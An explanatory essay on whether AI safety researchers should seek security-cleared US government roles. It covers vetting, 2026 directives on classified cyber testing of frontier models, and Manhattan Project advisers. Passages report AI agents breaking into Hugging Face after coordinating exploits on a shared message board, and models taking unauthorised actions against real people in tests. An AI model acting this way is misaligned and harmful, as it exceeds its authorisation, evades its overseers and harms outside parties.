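# Whether AI safety researchers should seek security-cleared government roles

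## What a security clearance is and which AI jobs need one

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Some government decisions about advanced AI rest on classified information, and only people with a clearance can take part in them. Jobs that require a clearance, called cleared roles, exist in government, at contractors and at laboratories. A cleared role gives an AI safety researcher access to classified information and perhaps influence over government decisions. It also brings close vetting, limits on what the researcher may say in public, and the risk of removal over past writing or associations.

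AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems might cause large-scale harm, through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and how to prevent it. The field is fairly small, and its researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at universities, at nonprofits and in government testing bodies. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that took shape around Oxford from about 2009 and tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its members first became known for giving to global health charities. A good number later came to think that advanced AI might threaten human survival, and donors from the movement funded much of the safety field's early growth. *AI policy in the US government*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, recommends such work as possibly the best way for a well-suited person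 to have a social impact. Plenty of safety researchers, though, have never called themselves effective altruists, and some dislike the label.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

Classified information is official information that a government restricts by law or order because its release could harm national security. The United States has three levels of classification, based on the harm expected from a leak. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues published by the research organisation RAND, a leak of Confidential material could reasonably cause "damage" to national security, a leak of Secret material "serious damage", and a leak of Top Secret material "exceptionally grave damage". A clearance at one level also covers the levels below it.

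Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is material, mostly intelligence, held in compartments that a Top Secret holder needs separate permission to access. It is not a fourth level above Top Secret, though it is often mistaken for one. Job advertisements write a Top Secret clearance with SCI access as TS/SCI, and many intelligence roles require it.

The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, grants its own "access authorizations", called L and Q, because its staff handle Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, as well as ordinary classified material. When staff move between agencies, a Q counts as a Top Secret clearance and an L as a Secret one, according to *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers.

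Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person sees only the classified material that their job requires. Someone who tests models for hacking ability has no right to read intelligence on Chinese chip supplies, even if it is classified at the same level as the material they work with. A clearance therefore may not show someone the whole picture, because what they see depends on their post and on the people who decide what it requires.

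AI companies also use the word "confidential", which causes some confusion. An engineer who handles the weights of an unreleased frontier model (the numbers that make up one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) may be bound to very tight secrecy by an employment contract and trade secret law, but needs no clearance. The company chooses who sees the weights and may publish them. The government makes those choices for classified information, and a person who leaks it may go to prison. Theft of trade secrets can also be a crime, so the two differ more in who can release the information than in how seriously the law treats a breach. A safety researcher at a leading company may therefore know more than most cleared officials about what the newest model can do, but nothing about what a foreign intelligence service is doing with it.

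### From job offer to access

A researcher needs a conditional job offer before the clearance process can begin. A government agency, or a contractor that already does cleared work, then sponsors the applicant. The job itself must require classified access (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*), so an agency cannot sponsor someone merely because a clearance might be useful later.

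The applicant then fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, money, drug use, foreign travel, foreign contacts and certain associations. A false or missing answer can hurt an applicant more than the fact it conceals. The government expects applicants to answer in their own words, without relying on AI tools. A simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, will eventually replace the SF-86, but the government collected only a few hundred of them in the spring of 2026.

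After a first round of database checks, some agencies issue an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time. A full investigation follows. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, but the CIA, the FBI and the State Department can run their own, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit. An investigator checks the applicant's answers against records and, at the higher levels, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The intelligence agencies say these people include friends, neighbours, supervisors and co-workers. Most agencies do not use a polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do, and they may also require a medical or psychological examination.

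An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency, not the investigator, reads the file and decides the case under 13 adjudicative guidelines, which cover concerns such as foreign influence and outside activities. The guidelines are the same across government, but agencies differ in the risks they will accept and may add their own requirements, so two agencies can reach opposite decisions on much the same history.

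A favourable decision makes the applicant eligible for access to classified information. Before getting access, the new employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, and attend any security briefing the post requires. The agreement's obligations continue after the job ends. Many clearance holders must also submit certain writing to the government for prepublication review.

Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Investigators used to reopen a person's file every five to ten years. Automated checks now run throughout the person's service and cover criminal activity, credit, suspicious financial activity, foreign travel, terrorism, public records and anything else the agency adds. DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Cleared staff must still update their questionnaire every five years and report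 changes in their lives, as well as behaviour by themselves or others that might signal a risk. If they move to a job without classified access, the clearance may go inactive, but the finding of eligibility stays valid for a set period and a later employer can use it.

### Waiting times and the cleared population

The reported time to get a clearance depends a good deal on which applicants the government counts. The latest government-wide figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. In the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90 per cent of cases averaged 85 days from start to finish at the tier that includes Secret clearances and 148 days at the tier that includes Top Secret. The Top Secret tier had averaged 220 days two quarters earlier. The council's targets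 are 40 and 75 days, about half the current times.

Contractors wait longer. DCSA's latest averages for industry are 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret, as ClearanceJobs reported from a meeting of the government's industrial security committee. The gap is partly because these averages include the slowest tenth of cases. Another reason is that the government-wide numbers include many military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). Of the 243 days, the investigation takes 97 and adjudication 126, so more than half the wait comes after the investigation ends.

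The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* says clearance for the intelligence agencies takes nine to twelve months on average, and that an existing clearance may not shorten it. Applicants there get no final job offer until the process ends. Elsewhere, people often start sooner. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that roughly 80 per cent of workers under vetting can begin on a preliminary decision. But only about half of agencies had supplied data, and the figure includes many jobs with no classified access, so a researcher seeking a TS/SCI post should not count on starting early.

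Older statistics on processing times may be unreliable. GAO checked the figures that seven agencies had reported for spring 2024 and found 86 per cent of the timeliness data inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. Much of the data given to Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so the recent fall in processing times is more believable than any comparison with earlier years such as 2022.

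Clearances are fairly common. According to GAO, about 5.4 million people were eligible for classified access or a sensitive post in October 2022, and about 5 million of them were tied to the Defense Department. By early fiscal year 2026, the department's own count of eligible people was roughly 5.5 million. ClearanceJobs reported that only 2.2 to 2.4 million of those were in jobs that gave them access; the rest had left such jobs or never needed the access. The last published count by level put the number of people with Top Secret clearances at 1.3 million in 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

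The clearance process has started to involve AI, though it is hard to tell how much AI has changed it by late 2026. In June, Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at DCSA, told a conference that AI could cut parts of vetting from "months to hours". He described software that makes many very small decisions and hands a senior analyst a package of evidence, but he did not name the systems, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. DCSA promises decision-support tools for adjudicators in its plan for 2026 to 2028. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's New Strategic Plan Puts Delivery Deadlines on Security Clearance Modernization* (2026) quotes the plan's promise that "people will own every trust decision".

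That promise is slightly at odds with eVetting, a service that adjudicates simpler cases automatically, without manual review by agencies. Thirty-nine agencies use it, against a target of 68. But eVetting has been spreading since 2018, and the Performance Accountability Council presents it as automation, not AI. The council credits this year's faster investigations to DCSA's reforms in general. Automated checks also create work for people. In one quarter of 2026, the backlog of continuous-vetting alerts that needed an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000. A researcher with foreign co-authors and a long public record probably won't count as a simple case, so they may gain little from these changes for now.

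### Which AI jobs need a clearance

A job needs a clearance if the work requires access to classified information. Federal vacancy notices list the clearance required, from "Not Required" to "Top Secret", according to ClearanceJobs, so applicants can check this for any advertised civil service job. Outside the civil service, requirements are less consistent but still fairly predictable.

Intelligence agencies clear everyone they hire, technical and policy staff alike. Much of the Defense Department's AI work also needs a clearance, although the department funds a lot of open research at universities. At the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), staff near the weapons programmes normally have a Q clearance, and some computer scientists start on unclassified projects while they wait for one. In the White House, National Security Council staff normally need TS/SCI,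 as do some people at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the budget office whose work involves defence or intelligence. 80,000 Hours counts these White House jobs among the hardest to get, and they often go to people with long-standing relationships in government.

Other employers require a clearance for some jobs but not others. Two in the Commerce Department are of particular interest to AI researchers. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export controls on AI chips and draws on intelligence for some of that work. The department's AI testing centre was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, then renamed CAISI and later CAISSI. A tester there who studies a public model with public methods doesn't need a clearance, but one who checks whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may need Restricted Data to judge its answers. The State Department, research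 contractors such as RAND, and the AI companies' own national security teams also have a mix of cleared and uncleared jobs. In Congress, aides to the intelligence and armed services committees commonly hold clearances, while members see classified material by virtue of their office, without vetting.

Most congressional staff don't need a clearance, including most people who draft AI bills for individual members or for the commerce and science committees. Many civilian agency jobs carry only a "public trust" designation, which requires a background check but gives no access to classified information. State governments, think tanks and nearly all technical safety research jobs at AI companies don't require a clearance either. A researcher can therefore spend a whole career on AI legislation, standards or model testing without needing one.

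Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, though the government rarely grants limited access to a foreigner with a skill it cannot find elsewhere. This excludes a large share of the AI researchers who work in the United States. Naturalised citizens qualify. Dual citizens also qualify under government-wide rules, whatever their other country, and do not have to give up their second citizenship or its passport. Individual agencies may be stricter and may consider US relations with the other country. Most federal jobs require citizenship even when they do not require a clearance. Non-citizens have more options at think tanks, and some congressional offices can employ green card holders.

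Britain has a comparable system. Security Check (SC) clearance allows regular work with SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material, including intelligence agency staff. SC vetting relies mainly on a questionnaire and criminal, credit and security service records. DV adds a long, personal interview, a closer look at the applicant's finances, and conversations with referees. As in the United States, the employer must sponsor the applicant, but the nationality rule is looser. Vetting staff mainly look for enough years of UK residence, commonly five for SC and ten for DV, though the intelligence agencies and certain reserved posts require British citizenship. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has generally advertised its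 research posts with lighter checks than SC or DV and asked for higher clearance only in particular roles.

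## Which decisions about advanced AI are now taken in classified settings

President Trump issued two directives in June 2026 that require a security clearance for deciding whether a frontier model is so good at hacking that the government should treat it as a special case. Companies, legislatures and civilian agencies still make most other decisions about frontier models, though they now make some of them out of public view for reasons unrelated to classification.

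The directives were a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, which showed that AI could find software flaws faster than the usual process could patch them. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks and described the model's abilities as a "step function change", according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. White House officials disagreed about how far to go. An early draft of the order would have given the government a mandatory 90-day review of new models, but the pro-industry side reduced this to a voluntary 30-day review, The Next Web reported.

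### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly in charge of a new review process and gave them 60 days to set it up. The NSA handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity for the Defense Department, and CISA defends civilian federal networks. The Commerce Department has only a right to be consulted, through its standards institute, NIST.

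The three bodies first have to build a classified benchmarking process, in effect a set of secret tests, to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the level of ability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no reason for the secrecy. Two plausible reasons are that a good test of hacking ability may contain working attack methods and that a company could train its model on published questions.

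The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, who also commands US Cyber Command, then decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A cleared researcher could plausibly contribute by writing test questions, running them on a new model, or explaining to the director what a score means. The order also allows officials to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some results may reach people outside government.

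Designation alone doesn't oblige a company to do anything. Under the voluntary part of the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that get it early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order has no criteria for the choice, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, so officials' say in it could become one of their more valuable powers.

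The order also states that it should not be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. A company could learn from the NSA that its model is covered, decline to share it, and release it the next day without breaching the order. The designation still affects others in practice, because CISA is supposed to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

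All of this concerns only cyber capabilities. The order sets up no classified tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, or whether it might deceive its developers or resist their control, which are the dangers many AI safety researchers work on. Horizon expects other agencies to play a larger role if AI causes similar alarm in biology, though it notes that many people doubt this will happen soon.

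### What National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 adds

The companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers how the military and intelligence agencies buy, test and use AI. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden that had made the Commerce Department's testing centre the industry's main contact for voluntary model testing. The new memorandum does not name Commerce.

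Part of the new policy is secret, because the memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days. Within 120 days, the NSA and the director of national intelligence (DNI), who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, had to propose standard methods for testing AI in national security work. They may publish some of these "where appropriate" and keep the rest at whatever classification level the content requires. The DNI must also give priority to intelligence on foreign AI, including chips, models and how other governments regulate them.

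Some of the work would be familiar to a safety researcher. Agencies must prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In the memorandum, "controllable" means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it, which is close to what many safety researchers study under other names. The purpose may be less familiar to them than the methods, because the aim is a system that a commander can depend on.

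The NSA's AI Security Center is to form partnerships with willing developers to protect their models from theft and from distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises that attack a model to find its weaknesses, and help with vetting company staff. The memorandum also gives the government some leverage that the order does not. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier may be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

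The main tasks under the two directives are as follows.

| Body | June order | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps build the benchmark; its director designates covered models | Forms security partnerships with companies; proposes test methods with the DNI |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Contributes to a joint AI security strategy |
| Homeland Security (CISA) | Helps build the benchmark; directs civilian agencies' cyber defences | Contributes to the joint strategy |
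| Defense Department | Strengthens its own systems | Updates its rules on autonomous weapons; speeds up buying of frontier models |
| Director of national intelligence | No task | Leads intelligence work on foreign AI |
| Energy Department | No task | Helps plan high-security computing; develops AI for national security missions |
| Commerce Department | Advises on the benchmark and the voluntary framework | No task |
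| State Department | No task | Plans how to share findings with allies |

Work on the benchmark, the annex, the foreign intelligence and the use of AI on secret networks requires a clearance. Some people doing related work won't need one, since Treasury's clearinghouse has to deal with software companies and utilities, where many staff are uncleared. Horizon also describes an effort by the NSA and Cyber Command to study how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. This is a safety question in the ordinary sense, but hardly anyone outside government can work on it.

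### Rules that are secret but not classified

The same order produced the voluntary framework that companies are supposed to follow. The framework is unpublished but not classified, unlike the tests and thresholds, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

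On 4 August, officials went through the AI model evaluation framework with a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been relying largely on memory, according to sources in Axios's *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

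Most of what the public knows about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies would carry out a 30-day review, during which the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. The officials asked companies to send models that are nearly ready for release, so the government would see little of a model's earlier development.

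The limit on employees' access could matter a lot if it covers the developer's own staff, as Nolan (2026) suggested in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Companies often use an unreleased model internally for some time, and outside rules have mostly not covered this use. It is unclear from the leaks how the limit would work.

Critics on several sides objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies worried that customers would prefer models with government approval. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right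 coalition wanted the document published and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The White House had still not released the document as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A security clearance would not have got a researcher into that meeting. The attendees were invited company staff and the officials who ran it. An OpenAI policy employee with no clearance may know more about the framework than a cleared CIA analyst whose job is unrelated to it.

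A later agreement was more open. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four points and centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The pact is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were complying.

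### The October task force and the testing centre

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", named it the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

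There is little evidence so far that AI policy has moved into classified settings, although the choice of an intelligence chief to jointly lead Trump's AI task force might suggest it. Jay Clayton had been Director of National Intelligence for only two months. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor in New York, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Ferguson, a consumer protection and competition regulator, as the other head.

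*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Trump also said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies. Most of this work can be done without classified material. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. Clayton's staff can draw on intelligence for the report, so the published version may omit some of the reasoning.

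The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has lost some of its independence. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, November 2026). The details remain uncertain because the two spoke anonymously, to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

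Some critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think a direct line to the White House might bring it attention and money. It is short of money, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired Collin Burns as director in April and removed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its test reports.

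An informal reporting line doesn't make work classified, but it could mean that a CAISSI researcher's unclassified findings go no further than a White House office. Anyone who prefers a civilian post because they expect more openness has reason to ask who will see their findings before accepting.

### An intelligence agency or a civilian one

People who follow AI policy disagree about whether the NSA should judge models at all. The case for it is mainly that the agency has one of the government's largest groups of technical cyber experts, has years of experience securing classified networks, and can compare a model's abilities with attack methods that the government will not discuss in public. A civilian centre with a budget of $10 million would struggle to match that, at least for hacking.

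The case for a civilian agency also rests partly on experience. The Commerce centre already had voluntary agreements with frontier developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of cyber and biological capabilities, and it had tested foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. According to Horizon, OpenAI and other companies urged the government to keep this work there. Companies may well prefer a standards body to a spy agency as the first outsider to see an unreleased model, especially if they have customers abroad.

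The other argument is about accountability. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put frontier models under civilian-led federal oversight, said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmarks are good, or even relevant, because both the framework and the government's evaluations are hidden.

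Secrecy is easier to defend for some parts of an evaluation than for others. Few people would want the NSA to publish working attacks on banks, but it is much harder to justify hiding which models the government has tested, how the review works, or roughly what a model must be able to do before officials worry. A government tester can disclose even embarrassing results. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, as Nolan recounted.

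The government could also divide the work. The NSA's AI Security Center already cooperates with the Commerce centre on evaluations, according to Horizon. The Energy Department's laboratories, which have supercomputers, classified facilities and experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, could take over some tests. In 2025, when the centre's future was also in doubt, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could run such tests. A researcher who wanted to test models for weapons risks would probably need a clearance at any of these, but might not need one to do some of the same work at Commerce.

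### Decisions open to people without a clearance

Researchers can help shape state, federal and EU laws on AI incidents without a clearance. By September, Congress had not passed a law on which incidents companies must report, or on who should investigate them and how quickly. This gap became obvious in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. States have passed reporting laws, but these don't cover what happened there. The EU's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

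Technical standards are another open area. NIST can publish AI testing methods without using secret material, and under the June memorandum, rules for AI in national security systems should match the unclassified rules for other federal systems as far as possible. Someone without access to secret networks may therefore also shape practice on them by writing a widely used public standard.

Company policy probably matters most for now. Because the June order rules out licensing, developers still decide what to train, how long to test it, whether to use it internally and when to release it. The September pact includes a promise of independent audits, but companies still police themselves in most respects. A safety researcher at a developer can argue against a launch inside the company that decides on it, before any government tester has seen the model. Such a researcher faces confidentiality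 rules and commercial pressure, and may lose the argument.

People without security clearances can sometimes affect even how the government uses its powers. According to Horizon, the Bureau of Industry and Security had applied its AI export controls mainly to chips until June 2026, when the Commerce Department used them to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. Intelligence may have influenced that decision, but the legal power behind it is public, so lawyers, companies and researchers can argue openly about whether officials should use it on models again.

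### How much a cleared official knows that others don't

Some of the decisive information about AI is classified, and people sometimes cite this as a reason to take cleared roles. But much less of it is classified than was the case for nuclear weapons, because private companies build the models. The companies hold the weights, the training records and the results of early tests, and they watch their own staff use a model for weeks or months before release. The government's window under the June order is at most 30 days and depends on the company's consent.

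The memorandum acknowledges a "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to the defence and intelligence workforce, and directs agencies to buy faster to close it. In June 2026, then, an ordinary subscriber could often use a better model than a cleared analyst could at their desk. Faster buying may have narrowed the gap since then, but analysts won't learn how a company trained a model just because their agency bought it.

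The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test case because it was among the most important safety incidents of the year. OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a sort of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. Nolan reported that two of the researchers explained this in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models around the same time. Company staff were the first to understand these events, and the public learned about them from companies, though companies may have reported other incidents only to the government.

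A clearance gives access to much better information about other governments. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test what it does, but public tests can't show whether a foreign intelligence service has stolen an American company's weights, what a foreign military plans to do with AI, or how well an unreleased Chinese model performs. If anyone in Washington knows, the answers are probably classified. Those answers are central to some of the main debates in AI policy, such as how far ahead American companies are and whether the United States could safely slow down.

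Cleared testers may also be able to compare unreleased models from different companies, which the companies cannot do themselves. Anthropic knows its own unreleased models well but has no access to OpenAI's. Officials who run the same classified tests on both companies' models would see which is more dangerous as a hacking tool, and could notice a trend across the industry before anyone else. That advantage depends on several companies taking part and on the quality of the tests, which outsiders cannot judge.

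The value of a clearance depends on the question a researcher wants to answer. Someone who wants to find out whether training makes models deceptive would usually learn more at a frontier company. Classified evidence could change the conclusions of a researcher who works on theft of model weights, military use or an agreement with China. But need-to-know rules may still keep that researcher from seeing the relevant file, and seeing it wouldn't give them a say in the decision.

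### Too few experts

The strongest argument for joining may be how few technical people the government has for these tasks. In November 2025, before Mythos and the June directives added to the work, the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, published an interview study of the shortage of AI security experts in government. Horizon's account of the agencies suggests that staffing was still a problem in June 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which led much of the order's drafting and has a say at nearly every step, had a few dozen staff and had just lost some of those who worked on AI. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. Little was public about who at the Treasury would do its share of the work on the benchmark.

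Horizon concludes that people who know both AI and a security field such as cyber are extremely scarce, and that the months after June were among the best times to join. It was recruiting for its own fellowship in the same article, so it had reason to be enthusiastic, but the staffing figures support its view. In an office with a handful of technical people, one more can change what a test measures or how a senior official understands the result.

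The government has tried to hire faster. The order expands a programme that brings technologists into federal jobs for limited periods, and the memorandum directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers and to start a reserve of outside experts. Neither directive shortens the clearance process. At the average pace of early 2026, an expert who began Top Secret vetting on the day Trump signed the order would have finished in late October, nearly three months after the deadline for the benchmark. Unless new experts got interim clearances, people who were already cleared would have produced the first version of the benchmark.

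## What happened to scientists and officials who advised in secret

Experts in security-cleared government roles give advice that the public can't read. American physicists have given such advice since the Second World War, and the government has released enough of their papers to compare what they advised with what presidents decided. In the best-known cases, the physicists understood the weapon better than the people they were advising, but those people still rejected their advice.

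### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote a secret report on how the United States should first reveal the atomic bomb, which it had not yet tested. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany after the Nazis took power. Another member, Leo Szilard, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind and felt a duty to speak up about it.

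The Franck Report argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because scientists in Britain, France, Germany and Russia already knew the basic physics. It also warned that if the United States destroyed a Japanese city without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal to ban nuclear weapons. The report suggested showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved. Even if no ban was possible, the report favoured delaying the first demonstration, since an arms race would start the morning after it and the United States could use the extra time to extend its lead.

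The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb a little over four years later, in August 1949. The report's doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance looks less justified, because Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians still disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

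Five days after the report, four higher-ranking scientists gave the government the opposite advice. They were Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The four also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking them for ideas on cooperation. President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The government followed the advice that fitted its plans and mostly ignored the rest, so it is hard to say that even these four changed anything.

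Szilard tried to reach Truman directly that spring, but James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, refused to pass on his memorandum, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard then drafted a petition against using the bomb on Japan, at least until the United States had published its peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. Seventy other scientists in Chicago signed the final version, the *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who sent it through Colonel Kenneth Nichols to Groves. Groves held it until August. The Secretary of War's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman ever saw it.

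Secrecy also kept the number of signatures down. Many workers on the project didn't know they were making a bomb, so they had no reason to sign. At the Oak Ridge site, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

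None of these scientists could legally tell the public about their concerns before Hiroshima, and officials continued to edit their writing after the war. In January 1946, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked for permission to publish it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, compared the original with the published text. Some cuts concerned technical matters such as the importance of thorium, but others were purely political. Officials removed the warning that a surprise attack might ruin the chances of an international agreement, while Congress and diplomats were debating that issue. They also inked over a sentence, which Wellerstein deciphered only in 2014, saying that other nations might come to see the United States as a new Germany.

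Groves also looked for a way to punish Szilard. On 4 July 1945, while Szilard was still working on the petition, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a 1943 meeting with Szilard (Groves 1945, now titled *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). If Szilard had mentioned secret information there, Groves could have sought charges under the Espionage Act. He never found the evidence, and Szilard was largely unharmed but had little influence on nuclear policy. Few of the junior signatories stayed in weapons work after the war. According to the museum, many could not get clearance and others refused on moral grounds, so it is unclear how many lost a career they wanted.

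### The hydrogen bomb decision

The debate over the hydrogen bomb is a better test of secret advice, because this time the critics held official positions near the top of government. The General Advisory Committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee had almost always got its way on technical questions.

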